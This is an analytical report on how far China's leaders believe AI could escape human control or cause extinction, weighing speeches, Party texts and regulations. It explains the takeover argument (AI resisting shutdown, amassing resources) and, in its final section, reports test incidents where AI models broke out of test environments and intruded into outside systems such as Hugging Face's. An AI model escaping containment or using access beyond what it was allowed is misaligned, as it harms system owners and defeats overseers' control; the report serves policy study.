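# Whether China's leaders take AI extinction risk seriously, and what they could do if they judged foreign developers reckless

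## Who decides in Beijing, and how outsiders can infer what they believe

Chinese and American companies build nearly all of the world's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Some scientists and company heads in both China and the West warn that people could lose control of these systems and that everyone could die as a result. If China's top leaders share this fear, they have reasons to bargain with the United States, slow their own companies, or use pressure or force to stop foreign ones. If they see AI as one more strategic industry, they mainly have reason to race. It could take outsiders years to tell which view the leaders hold, because in either case China will talk about safety and keep building models.

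China's leaders do not publish their deliberations, so outsiders have to infer what they believe from speeches, Party documents, regulations, press commentary and the state's actions. How strongly each supports a conclusion depends on who produced it and why.

### How loss of control could end in extinction

Loss of control (失控, the usual phrase in Chinese official texts) means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over what happens to them.

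Roughly, the argument from loss of control to extinction is that developers cannot be sure what an AI system will pursue in situations its training did not cover, because they train it on data and feedback instead of writing its goals line by line. Almost any goal gives a system reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off, and to gather money and computing power, which help with most goals. People notice and correct a system while it is weaker than they are, but they may not be able to once it is stronger. Zhang (2026), in *The simple case for AI catastrophe, in four steps*, describes two ways people might then die: the system moves first against anyone who could interfere with it, or it uses up resources that living things need, as a side effect of its work. Neither requires malice, but both require the conditions that Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence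 Explosion* gives for an AI takeover, which are that an AI's aims conflict with humanity's and that it is able to overpower humanity.

The same reasoning appears in Chinese official media. In July 2026 the website of *Qiushi*, the leading theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, carried a commentary under the pen name Zhong Yan on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026) retold the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses ever more land and energy until the Earth is a dead rock under a heap of them. The commentary added that an AI system can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a path its designers never imagined.

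Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. An intelligence explosion (智能爆发) is the very fast progress that would result if each generation of AI helped build a better one. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a critique of recent warnings, El Louadi (2025) describes the classic argument for AI doom, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, and traces it to I. J. Good in 1965 and Bostrom in 2014. A sceptic can reject any step of this argument. A Chinese official, for example, may accept that AI agents sometimes escape human control and still doubt that any of them will become superintelligent.

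Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Chinese companies release many of their best models this way, and Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) put total downloads of the country's open-source models at more than 10 billion. If Beijing came to fear such models, rules for a handful of companies would not affect copies already downloaded.

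### Who makes AI policy

Xi Jinping is general secretary of the Communist Party, president of the state and chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. He also chairs the Politburo Standing Committee, which decides the largest questions. The committee has seven members, drawn from a Politburo of roughly 25, according to *Appendix A*, the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' guide to the structure of China's government. The Central Committee, with several hundred members, ranks below them, as does the State Council, the state's cabinet, led by Premier Li Qiang. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, mapped the AI bureaucracy in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026). He concludes that the Party holds the real power and exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies.

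The Party's central commissions sit between the leaders and the ministries, and two of them matter most for AI. Xi set up what became the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission in 2014. According to the Asia Society, he reportedly handed it to Cai Qi, his closest aide, in 2023. The Central Science and Technology Commission was created in 2023, when Xi was tightening his control of the science system (IGCC 2025). Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Standing Committee, chairs it.

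The ministries and agencies do the detailed work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the office of the cyberspace commission and has written most of the binding rules on AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planner, coordinates AI policy across ministries and runs "AI+", the drive to spread AI through the economy. The science ministry houses the office of the science commission and advises the leadership on where the technology is heading, while the industry ministry handles industrial uses and much of the technical testing. The foreign ministry conducts AI diplomacy through its Department of Arms Control. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence service, helps test models for cyber vulnerabilities, and its minister, Chen Yixin, has become a public voice on AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*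 (Rao, 2026) reports that his September 2026 essay listed six principal risks, one of them to the political regime. He does not mention human extinction in the essay, according to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026).

These roles have changed over time. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the science ministry led in the years after the 2017 national AI plan, and the CAC was marginal. The CAC then took over with its rules on algorithms and generated content. After ChatGPT appeared, the top leadership apparently gave the NDRC its coordinating role, without announcing it. A science ministry paper from 2019 therefore carries quite different authority from one published in 2026.

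Xi's instructions reach the ministries quickly. He spoke to the Politburo about AI on April 25, 2025, and by June 3 the industry minister had convened a meeting to act on his "important instructions", which the ministry turned into a programme for putting AI into factories, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's New National System*. Policy ideas also come from below the leadership. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) traced China's early AI regulations to their sources and found that academics, bureaucrats and journalists had shaped them before the state issued them. The Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics* explains that the commissions' general offices, rather than their chairmen, handle much of the daily business. A warning in a CAC document is therefore good evidence of what the regulator's staff and advisers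 think, but weaker evidence about the seven men on the Standing Committee, who set political direction and give approval but rarely work on the details. Sheehan also points out that the Chinese officials best placed to talk to Americans often hold little power, and that powerful officials often have little experience of such talks or little wish for them.

### Which texts carry the most authority

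American analysts of Chinese politics have long ranked official texts by their origin. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller 2013), a study of how Beijing signals before it uses force, gives the fullest account of this ranking. Statements by the general secretary rank highest, followed by those of Standing Committee members, ministers and provincial governors. Among newspapers, only *People's Daily* speaks for the Central Committee, and only in certain formats, chiefly editorials and, a step lower, "commentator articles". Ordinary signed articles in the paper do not commit the leadership, and neither does commentary from the state news agency Xinhua unless the agency transmits it as an authorised statement.

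Legal documents have their own hierarchy. The Law on Legislation distinguishes laws, administrative regulations and departmental rules, and a reader must check the issuing body as well as the title (Law Library of Congress, 2014). Notices, opinions and similar documents do not have the force of law (Climate Change Laws of the World). A document without legal force can still have political weight. For example, a Central Committee decision is not a statute, but ministries write regulations to carry it out. No official ranking combines the two hierarchies, so the order below is a rough combination of them.

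| Kind of text, highest first | Whose view it conveys |
|---|---|
| Speech or published remarks by Xi | The top leader's, in a version that officials have cleared |
| Decision of the Central Committee | The leadership's collective line |
| Remarks by other Politburo members | The agreed line, in that leader's field |
| Laws and binding regulations | What the state intends to enforce |
| *People's Daily* editorial or commentator article | The Central Committee's, on the matter of the day |
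| Ministry guidance without legal force | The ministry's and its expert advisers' |
| Signed or pen-named commentary in Party media | A view that the editors found acceptable, sometimes more |
| A scholar's article or interview | The scholar's own |

The order of the top two rows is open to argument, since a Central Committee decision commits the whole leadership while a speech may suit one occasion. The lower rows cause more trouble in practice, because a prestigious publication can make a text look more authoritative than it is. In January 2026 *People's Daily* printed *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a conversation about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, between a staff commentator and a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who also heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Its publication shows that the subject was acceptable in the Party's main newspaper,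 but the opinions are those of the two speakers. The November 2026 essay in which *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival is harder to interpret. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some readers take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

### Four levels of belief

"Taking the risk seriously" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about China comes from running them together. It helps to separate four beliefs that a leader might hold:

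1. AI carries risks as other technologies do.
2. Loss of control is possible some day.
3. Extinction is plausible within years.
4. Foreign developers are reckless enough to justify action against them.

Evidence that a leader is at one level is not evidence that the leader is at the next. In a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in 2024, the drafters said they could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Regulators would write that sentence whether they thought loss of control a remote possibility or expected catastrophe by 2030. Similarly, two outlets could run the same headline in September 2026 with different messages because a leader at level 2 fits both accounts. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, described authorities who regard the danger as serious enough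 to plan for. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers who largely see AI as powerful but governable.

Level 4 adds a judgement about other people. A leader could expect extinction within years but blame Chinese laboratories as much as American ones, or think that pressure on the Americans would only make them hurry. Criticising American companies is also different from arguing for action against them. Zhong blamed the neglect of safety on the American preference for market-led development, then called for international cooperation and better guardrails. "What Beijing believes" is shorthand for the beliefs of the handful of men on the Standing Committee, who may be at different levels.

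### Weighing a statement against an act

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Write B for the belief in question and E for the evidence. Then

P(B | E) = P(E | B) × P(B) / [P(E | B) × P(B) + P(E | not B) × P(not B)]

In words, we consider all the ways the evidence could have arisen and ask what share of them involves the belief. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

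Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that China's leaders hold level 3, the belief that extinction is plausible within years. Out of 100 possible governments, 20 would then hold the belief. Now the leaders make a statement that commits them to little, such as that AI must stay under human control. If 80% of the governments that hold the belief would say this, and 50% of the others would say it too, for diplomatic or other reasons, then 16 believing governments and 40 others make the statement. Since 16 of those 56 hold the belief, the observer should move from 20% to about 29%.

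A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it held the belief that the act suggests. Halting the country's own largest training runs might be one. Suppose that believing governments would do this with probability 0.4, since many would hesitate or fail to agree, and non-believing governments with probability 0.05. Out of 100 governments, 20 of them believers, 8 believers and 4 non-believers would then act, so seeing the act raises the probability of belief from 20% to about 67% (8 in 12). Believers are only half as likely to act as to speak, but the act is still far stronger evidence than a statement because so few non-believers would take it. If no such act occurs, the probability falls only to about 14%.

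An action by the Chinese government is evidence that its leaders fear extinction from AI only if a government without that fear would have been less likely to take it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the British summit of November 2023. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observes that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories and that Chinese officials had other reasons to attend, above all a fear of being excluded from international rule-making. If a government without the belief was just as likely to sign, the signature is not evidence of the belief. Even an expensive measure may be poor evidence. The CAC makes companies test and register their models before release, which takes time and money, but for most of the past five years its main concern was politically sensitive content, so a government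 with no fear of extinction would want those tests too.

Official statements are still useful evidence. Wong (2022), in a preliminary draft based on more than 10,000 *People's Daily* articles, argues that China plays up the importance of a foreign dispute in its official rhetoric before it escalates, to win support and reduce setbacks. Godwin and Miller describe warnings that come from increasingly senior speakers and grow more explicit, from "playing with fire" up to "forced to counterattack". If Beijing ever reached level 4, a similar series of warnings about AI would probably be among the first public signs, and it would be stronger evidence than any single phrase.

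### Standing sources of error

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to inferring what China's leaders believe. Sheehan, who knows the system well, warns that parts of his own map of it are informed speculation, and he could not confirm how the NDRC coordinates. Outsiders know even less about what officials say in meetings than about who runs them.

Translation also causes mistakes that are harder to notice. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. For years leaders have repeated that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and an English reader may take this as a promise to keep AI from escaping human control. Sheehan judged from the context that the phrase used to refer mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology. English translations of the *Qiushi* essay render 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion", which carries the ideas Good and Bostrom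 attached to that term, but some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as a burst of progress.

Officials also write in set phrases, so what has changed since the last text is usually the most informative part. Even then, specialists disagree. DigiChina's *Forum* asked several of them to read the official report of the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's most direct acknowledgment of safety concerns up to then. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed, and noted that the report mentioned neither large language models nor superintelligence. Both observations are accurate, but Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that Xi had not specified which risks he meant, so readers cannot tell whether the remark belongs at level 2 or level 3.

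Official outlets also repeat set phrases. *Watching the Watchers* (yaqil) tracked a phrase about relations with the United States that Xi introduced on May 14, 2026, and found it in four state channels within twelve hours. In July, the four questions about AI that Xi posed in his Shanghai speech reappeared in a Xinhua commentary dated the same day, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), and a week later in Zhong Yan's article. An analyst who treated four repetitions of the easily made statement above as four independent pieces of evidence would raise their estimate from 20% to about 62%, nearly as far as the act requiring a real sacrifice would justify. The correct estimate is still about 29%, because one person decided what to say and the others copied it.

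Many of the best-known remarks address foreigners. Xi gave the Shanghai speech at an international conference, where he also announced a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In October, Ding Xuexiang spoke of governing AI for the benefit of all humanity to a board of business leaders chaired by Apple's Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Such remarks are fully authoritative in Godwin and Miller's sense, but a government seeking partners would make them regardless of what it feared. Thirteen days after the Shanghai speech, a Politburo meeting called for deeper use of "AI+" and new forms of the intelligent economy, according to Jiemian News' *中共中央政治局：深入实施“人工智能+”行动，发展智能经济新形态* (2026). The contrast is only suggestive, because the meeting dealt with domestic demand and industrial upgrading, and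 AI safety would have been an odd item on its agenda.

Analysts make the last error when they search for quotations that fit the conclusion they want. In June 2026 the *Qiushi* website carried *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), from the Party magazine Hongqi Wengao, in which a contributor described AI as a production tool with no consciousness and dismissed talk of mysterious "digital life". Six weeks later the same website carried the paperclip story, in an article that quoted both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control and Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. The Chinese press is so large that a determined searcher will find an alarming sentence whether or not the leaders are alarmed. The probability of finding one is close to 1 in either case, so by Bayes' rule it is almost no evidence of what the leaders believe. The best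 protection is to choose the texts before reading them, for example every published report of a Politburo session on AI, and to count the ones that don't mention extinction.

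## What Xi and the Party's own publications have said

### Leadership texts from 2018 to 2025

The demand that AI be *anquan*, reliable and controllable goes back at least to the Politburo's first study session on the subject, in October 2018.

The Party added little in 2023. In April, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo met on the economy and called for attention to the development of general AI and, in the same sentence, to preventing risks. On May 30 Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the Party body that coordinates security policy. The only clause on AI in the official report calls for better "security governance" of internet data and artificial intelligence, and it appears next to a call to safeguard political security. Xi also told the commission to prepare for worst-case and extreme scenarios, but he was speaking of national security as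 a whole. A government worried about leaked data, foreign influence and unrest could have written the clause on AI even if it wasn't concerned about losing control of the technology.

In July 2024 the Central Committee, at a meeting known as the Third Plenum, adopted a long decision on reform. In one sentence it promised to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou's translation for DigiChina. The sentence is in a passage on public safety that also covers natural disasters, food and medicines, and biological hazards. Elsewhere the decision lists AI among the strategic industries that the state should promote.

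The Economist's *Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?* (2024) saw this as Xi's clearest signal yet that he takes fears of catastrophe seriously. It also quoted a study guide for Party officials that tied AI to "the fate of all mankind" and told them to abandon "uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety.

Sceptics answer that Party documents of this length contain a few points on which the leaders want action, along with phrases kept for continuity with older texts and truisms that officials can cite later to show they had thought of everything. One line in a list could be any of these. Xi also talks about balancing growth against safety in the whole economy. The line about the fate of mankind is harder to dismiss, since ordinary economic policy gives no reason to include it. But a study guide can only explain a decision, not add to it, and the line may not refer to extinction, since a technology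 could also decide the fate of mankind by making some countries strong and others weak.

Listing AI next to biohazards is weaker evidence of concern about extinction than it looks, because governments also plan for floods and food poisoning, which they don't expect to end the human race. The listing does seem to have been meant seriously, though. China then revised its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025, and Mint, an Indian newspaper, reported that the authorities had added AI to the plan alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Mint also cited people familiar with the government's thinking, who said that officials did not want to regulate too much for fear of leaving China in second place behind the United States. All of this is what one would expect from a government at level 1, which regards AI as risky in the way that other technologies are.

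The April 2025 study session was the Politburo's first on AI since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is the official account, and its headline is about self-reliance, applications and orderly development. Six paragraphs report Xi's speech. The first four deal with AI's strategic importance, chips and basic software, data and computing power, and funding and talent. Only the fifth is about risk, and in it Xi says AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The sixth is about international cooperation.

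Wagner and Zhou pointed out that documents at this level usually give safety a sentence or two, so a whole paragraph was unusual. There is still a strong case that the session was really about something else. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, called the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek that winter the obvious reason for holding it. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society read the passage on chips as a response to what the leaders probably saw as an existential threat, by which he meant falling behind the United States. That fear is a reason to build faster. The Politburo's guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, and Helen Toner took the choice of speaker as a further sign that the newest systems did not especially interest the leaders.

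In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, circulated documents at the Paris AI summit. One of its ambitions was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. Two months later Xi called for early warning without specifying the risks. His drafters may have meant the risks the association had described but preferred not to name them, or they may have adapted the language of the emergency plan, which covers every kind of disaster.

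### Loss of control enters Xi's speeches

Xi returned to the subject in January 2026, but published accounts disagree about where he warned of losing control. He addressed senior officials at the Central Party School on January 20. According to Trivium China, a consultancy, Xinhua disclosed four days later that the speech had prominently featured the balance between AI development and its security risks. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that Xi told a gathering of officials that month that AI was as transformative as the steam engine, and that China must not let it "spiral out of control". He also chaired a Politburo session on future industries on January 30, according to *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for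 China Studies, writing for DigiChina, says he gave the warning at a Politburo session that month and was referring to future technologies in general. She therefore counts his July speech in Shanghai as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI.

The disagreement matters because Xi was not addressing foreigners in January, so a warning to Chinese officials about AI itself would be better evidence of concern than the same words in Shanghai. The Star's account supports the view that he gave such a warning. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25*, written within two weeks of the Party School session, is more cautious. It attributes the reference to state media after a leadership study session, not to Xi.

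The state published the full text of Xi's July 17, 2026 speech to the World AI Conference, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026). Risk was the second of his four points. He asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险, sometimes translated as intrinsic and derivative) and to build laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". Near the end he called for precise and effective oversight and for constant refinement of measures to "forestall loss of control".

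Some of these phrases were not new. "Always under human control" appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, and monitoring, early warning and emergency response came from the 2025 session. The distinction between inherent and secondary risks is more informative. An inherent risk comes from the AI system itself, while a secondary risk, such as fraud or job losses, comes from how people use it. Arcesati sees the distinction as a hint that Xi may worry about flaws in the design of models, and perhaps about unpredictable behaviour. But she finds no clear sign, in the speech or elsewhere, that China's leaders are concerned about misaligned goals in the sense that AI safety researchers intend. The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay on human control. On her reading, the essay took human control to include preserving human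 judgement and agency in a society full of AI, which people can lose even if no AI system rebels.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), interprets the speech more strongly, as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo's quotation joins the start of one sentence to the end of the next, which puts AI's "staggering speed" closer to loss of control than it was in the speech. The basic inference is still sound, since nobody refines measures against something they believe is impossible. But Xi did not say how or how soon control might fail, or what would happen to people if it did, and he did not mention extinction or superintelligence. In the same paragraph as "always under human control", he also objected to "overstretching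 the national security concept", a familiar complaint about American export controls.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group noticed that the risk passage was prominent, whereas leaders' earlier remarks on AI had put safety at the bottom or mentioned it dutifully among other topics. The comparison with April 2025 is not quite fair, because a speech to foreign guests on global governance would naturally give risk more room than a Politburo session on industry. Lu has better evidence from a national science and technology conference a few days earlier, where Xi had also given AI safety more substantive attention. She links the change to the progress of Chinese models, which are now close enough to the frontier that the safety of frontier systems has become a domestic problem for Beijing instead of a distant one. She adds that showing concern helps China win trust and customers abroad, and leaves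 open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

Four months after the Shanghai speech, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), which contains the most alarming sentence in this record from a central Party organ. The essay's three parts cover the practical challenges of governing AI globally, the weaknesses of existing institutions, and remedies.

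The sentence comes in the first part, at the end of a list of dangers that cross borders. Qing Yuan begins with forged audio of politicians and automated attacks on water and power systems, and goes on to autonomous weapons that shorten the time for decisions in war. Then the author introduces something "more worrying still" and makes three claims, which differ in how certain they are:

- Frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints.
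- In the course of an intelligence explosion (智能爆发), AI may develop goals that do not match what humans expect.
- Major safety risks that threaten human survival may even appear.

Qing Yuan states the first claim as fact and hedges the other two. The three claims follow the order of the standard argument for AI catastrophe, from weak control to misaligned goals to a threat to everyone. Qing Yuan also writes that advanced agents show signs of continuous self-evolution and have capabilities that traditional evaluation cannot predict. Zhong Yan's July commentary attributed its most alarming claims to named people and quoted a sceptic, whereas Qing Yuan attributes the warnings to nobody else and gives no opposing view.

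The timing of the threat to survival depends on what the author means by 智能爆发 ("intelligence explosion"). If the term has its technical meaning, the threat depends on an event that has not happened yet and may be far off or never come. If it means only a burst of progress, that burst is presumably already under way, and the threat sounds closer but less like the scenario that Western researchers describe. Chinese verbs have no tense to settle this, and the essay gives no date or probability.

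In the essay's section on remedies, Qing Yuan repeats Xi's passage on inherent and secondary risks almost word for word, including the early-warning systems, the human control and the objection to stretching the concept of national security. The sentence about human survival has no counterpart in Xi's speech. Someone chose to add it, and the journal's editors, who screen its contents carefully, published it.

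It is not known who Qing Yuan is. Chinese Party bodies often publish under invented names, and *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda* (2013) describes a network of writing teams whose pseudonyms look like journalists' names but let insiders recognize which unit is speaking. Many of these names are puns. China Media Project's *the repetition complex* (2025) gives the example of Zhong Caiwen, a name used jointly by writing groups at the Central Propaganda Department and the Party's financial and economic commission. *The Chinese Communist Party's Use of Homophonous Pen Names* (Gitter and Fang, 2018) concludes that commentary under such names accurately conveys the Party's views. Qing Yuan is not known to be one of these names, which makes it much harder to tell whose views the essay represents.

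No known public source identifies who writes as Qing Yuan (青原). The name contains no obvious pun on a department, whereas the pen name Qiu Shi (秋石) sounds like the journal's title. *Qiushi* normally prints a contributor's post, as it did in May for Yu Xiaohui, the head of a research institute under the industry ministry, but it gives none for Qing Yuan. This suggests a writing team or the journal's own staff more than an outside scholar, but it doesn't show whether the byline belongs to a team that speaks for a central department or to a few editors filling a regular column on AI. CSIS's *Original Source* calls *Qiushi* a highly authoritative guide to the official position, and ministers and provincial leaders write many of its articles. The essay is therefore unlikely to contradict the leadership's line, though not every sentence in it necessarily states that line.

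The proposed remedies are mild compared with the danger. Qing Yuan wants faster research on trustworthy AI and on tools to detect risks, respect for each country's choice of regulation, and help for developing countries with computing power and training. Qing Yuan mentions safety red lines that no one may cross but does not say where they lie, and in the same sentence asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The article does not call for a pause, a limit on computing power or slower research.

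In the essay, Qing Yuan lists joint risk assessment and control of military AI among the key areas where cooperation has stalled, and blames mistrust between the major powers. Qing Yuan recommends starting with the less sensitive topics of climate warning systems, public health monitoring, disaster relief and services that improve people's lives. Someone who expected human extinction within a few years would probably not start there. But the plan could make sense to someone who thinks the danger is real but distant, or who believes Washington would refuse anything harder. Qing Yuan gives the second reason, writing that rival geopolitical camps put a full consensus out of reach in the short term.

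The threat to survival also supports the essay's argument for international cooperation. Qing Yuan next says that such risks cross borders and no country can handle them alone, then turns to the United Nations and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization. An author who wanted to promote Chinese-led institutions would have found the sentence useful whether or not anyone in the leadership worries about that threat.

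### A tool without a mind, or a reason to slow down

Other Party publications had printed quite different views earlier in the year. The June article that described AI as a production tool without consciousness appeared in *Red Flag Manuscript* (*Hongqi Wengao*), a magazine that CSIS identifies as a *Qiushi* publication. In it, Yang Jianlei, a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing, also denies that AI has any judgement of values or moral responsibility, and warns that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. His main worries are China's dependence on foreign training chips and its habit of following others' technical paths. He objects to what he calls the worship of large models and recommends smaller, specialised ones for industry.

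Yang's article contradicts Qing Yuan's less than it seems to. Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous without having a mind in Yang's sense, and Yang also calls for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in the words of Xi's 2025 speech. The magazine had invited him and two other scholars to write "for readers' reference". In their introductory note, the editors listed misaligned values among the risks of AI, and the next contributor, Wang Xiaowei, complained that people were already using the technology deeply before they had examined its dangers. Quoting Yang as the Party's answer to those who warn of AI extinction risk would therefore misrepresent the feature.

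The *People's Daily* dialogue of January 9, 2026, goes furthest in the other direction. China Daily printed English excerpts the following month as *Superintelligence development* (Zeng, 2026). In them, Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who took part in the dialogue, denies that superintelligence is comparable to any earlier tool. He expects it to be a life-like entity with its own consciousness and thoughts that humans often could not follow. If its goals differed even slightly from human values, he says, its abilities could magnify the difference into catastrophe. Developers now give models human values mainly by training them on people's ratings of their answers, and he thinks this method will probably fail for superintelligence.

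Zeng draws the policy conclusion that Qing Yuan avoids. He thinks it is better to "slow down a bit" and lay a foundation for safety than to lead society into a perilous and irreversible situation. He adds that countries with advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence without rules. Those countries include China as well as the United States. Party editors will print an argument for slowing down, although China Daily noted that the views were not necessarily its own. They had also printed Yu Xiaohui's article in *Qiushi*, which treats AI as a strategic question about what China can seize.

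### How far the wording goes

For each text, the table gives the highest level of belief, out of four, that the wording alone supports. The leaders' private level of belief could be higher or lower.

| Text | Key phrase | Risk named | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security meeting, May 2023 | "Security governance" of data and AI | None in particular | 1 |
| Central Committee decision, July 2024 | Oversight systems for AI safety | AI among public hazards | 1 |
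| Politburo session, April 2025 | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | Not specified | 1, perhaps 2 |
| *People's Daily* dialogue, January 2026 | "Slow down a bit" | Superintelligence with the wrong goals | 2, near 3 |
| Yang in Red Flag Manuscript, June 2026 | A "production tool" | Foreign dependence, misplaced panic | 1 |
| Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 | "Forestall loss of control" | Loss of control, misuse | 2 |
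| Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Risks that threaten human survival | Misaligned goals, extinction | 2, near 3 |

Matt Sheehan calls the *Qiushi* wording the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, and the table supports this. Zeng was as blunt but made his statement in his own name, and Xi, who has far more authority, used milder words. Neither Zeng nor Qing Yuan reaches level 3, because neither says the catastrophe could come within years.

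The language changed in 2026, when Xi began to mention loss of control in his own speeches and the Party's leading theory journal began to mention human survival. Filler tends to stay the same, so the theory that such language is filler explains the texts of 2023 and 2024 well but those of 2026 less well. Diplomacy is a better sceptical explanation for the change, because China was founding an international organisation in those months and a frightening common danger helped its case. But that motive cannot account for remarks to Chinese officials in January or to Chinese scientists in July, so a full text of either would be better evidence than another public speech.

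A second sceptical explanation is that the leaders do fear AI, but because of what people might do with it. Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, and the state security minister's September essay fits that reading. "Under human control" would then partly mean control by the right people. This explains much of the record, including the first half of Qing Yuan's list of dangers, but it doesn't explain a sentence about AI systems whose goals differ from humanity's.

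Editors would be more likely to print the *Qiushi* sentence if the Standing Committee believed extinction plausible within years (level 3), but they might well print it if the leaders merely tolerated the idea, as they evidently tolerate Zeng's. Any figure for how much the sentence should change an observer's estimate is a guess. If it were twice as likely to appear under a level 3 leadership as under any other, an observer who had put the chance of level 3 at 20% should raise it to about 33%. The evidence for level 2 is much stronger, because Xi himself has asked for measures against loss of control in a text that his officials cleared word by word.

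None of these texts comes near level 4, the belief that foreign developers are reckless enough to justify action against them. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries", plainly the United States above all, of imposing export controls, splitting the AI supply chain and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. These are all complaints that America is keeping AI from others, whereas a government that wanted American laboratories to stop would complain that their work is dangerous.

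## How Beijing reacted to American AI incidents and warnings in 2026

American developers gave Beijing several chances to make that complaint in 2026. In July OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into another company's systems, and in September researchers at Anthropic, another leading American developer, warned that AI could destroy humanity. Chinese officials don't choose when such events happen, so their reactions are less rehearsed than their speeches.

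### The Hugging Face intrusion

In mid-July Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for download, found an intrusion in its production systems. Within days OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken in. OpenAI had been testing how well they could find and exploit security flaws. Its researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions to measure their full capabilities, but had not given them direct internet access. The models got out of the test environment anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and searched its servers. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

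The July 24 commentary on the *Qiushi* website that retold the paperclip story was a response to this incident. Zhong Yan opens by saying that what people have long feared has finally happened, and compares the models to an exam candidate who runs out of the hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Most of the article explains how this could happen without malice. Near the end, Zhong criticizes the European Union for regulating too strictly for innovation to flourish, and blames the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying little attention to safety. Zhong thinks the American approach is very likely to let the technology go off the rails, and cites the OpenAI incident as proof.

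One accident at one company is weak evidence for judging a country's whole approach. The contrast with China also lasted only a few weeks. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a British testing environment, as The Straits Times reported.

Zhong expresses some fear as well as blame, writing that more people now regard loss of control as a real risk and no longer as science fiction. But Zhong firmly rejects refusing to develop or use AI, and instead asks the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently, fit guardrails and define which decisions agents may make on their own. One of the two intruding models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released, yet Zhong does not ask OpenAI to shelve it or to let outsiders inspect it. A writer at level 4 would probably have addressed that model first.

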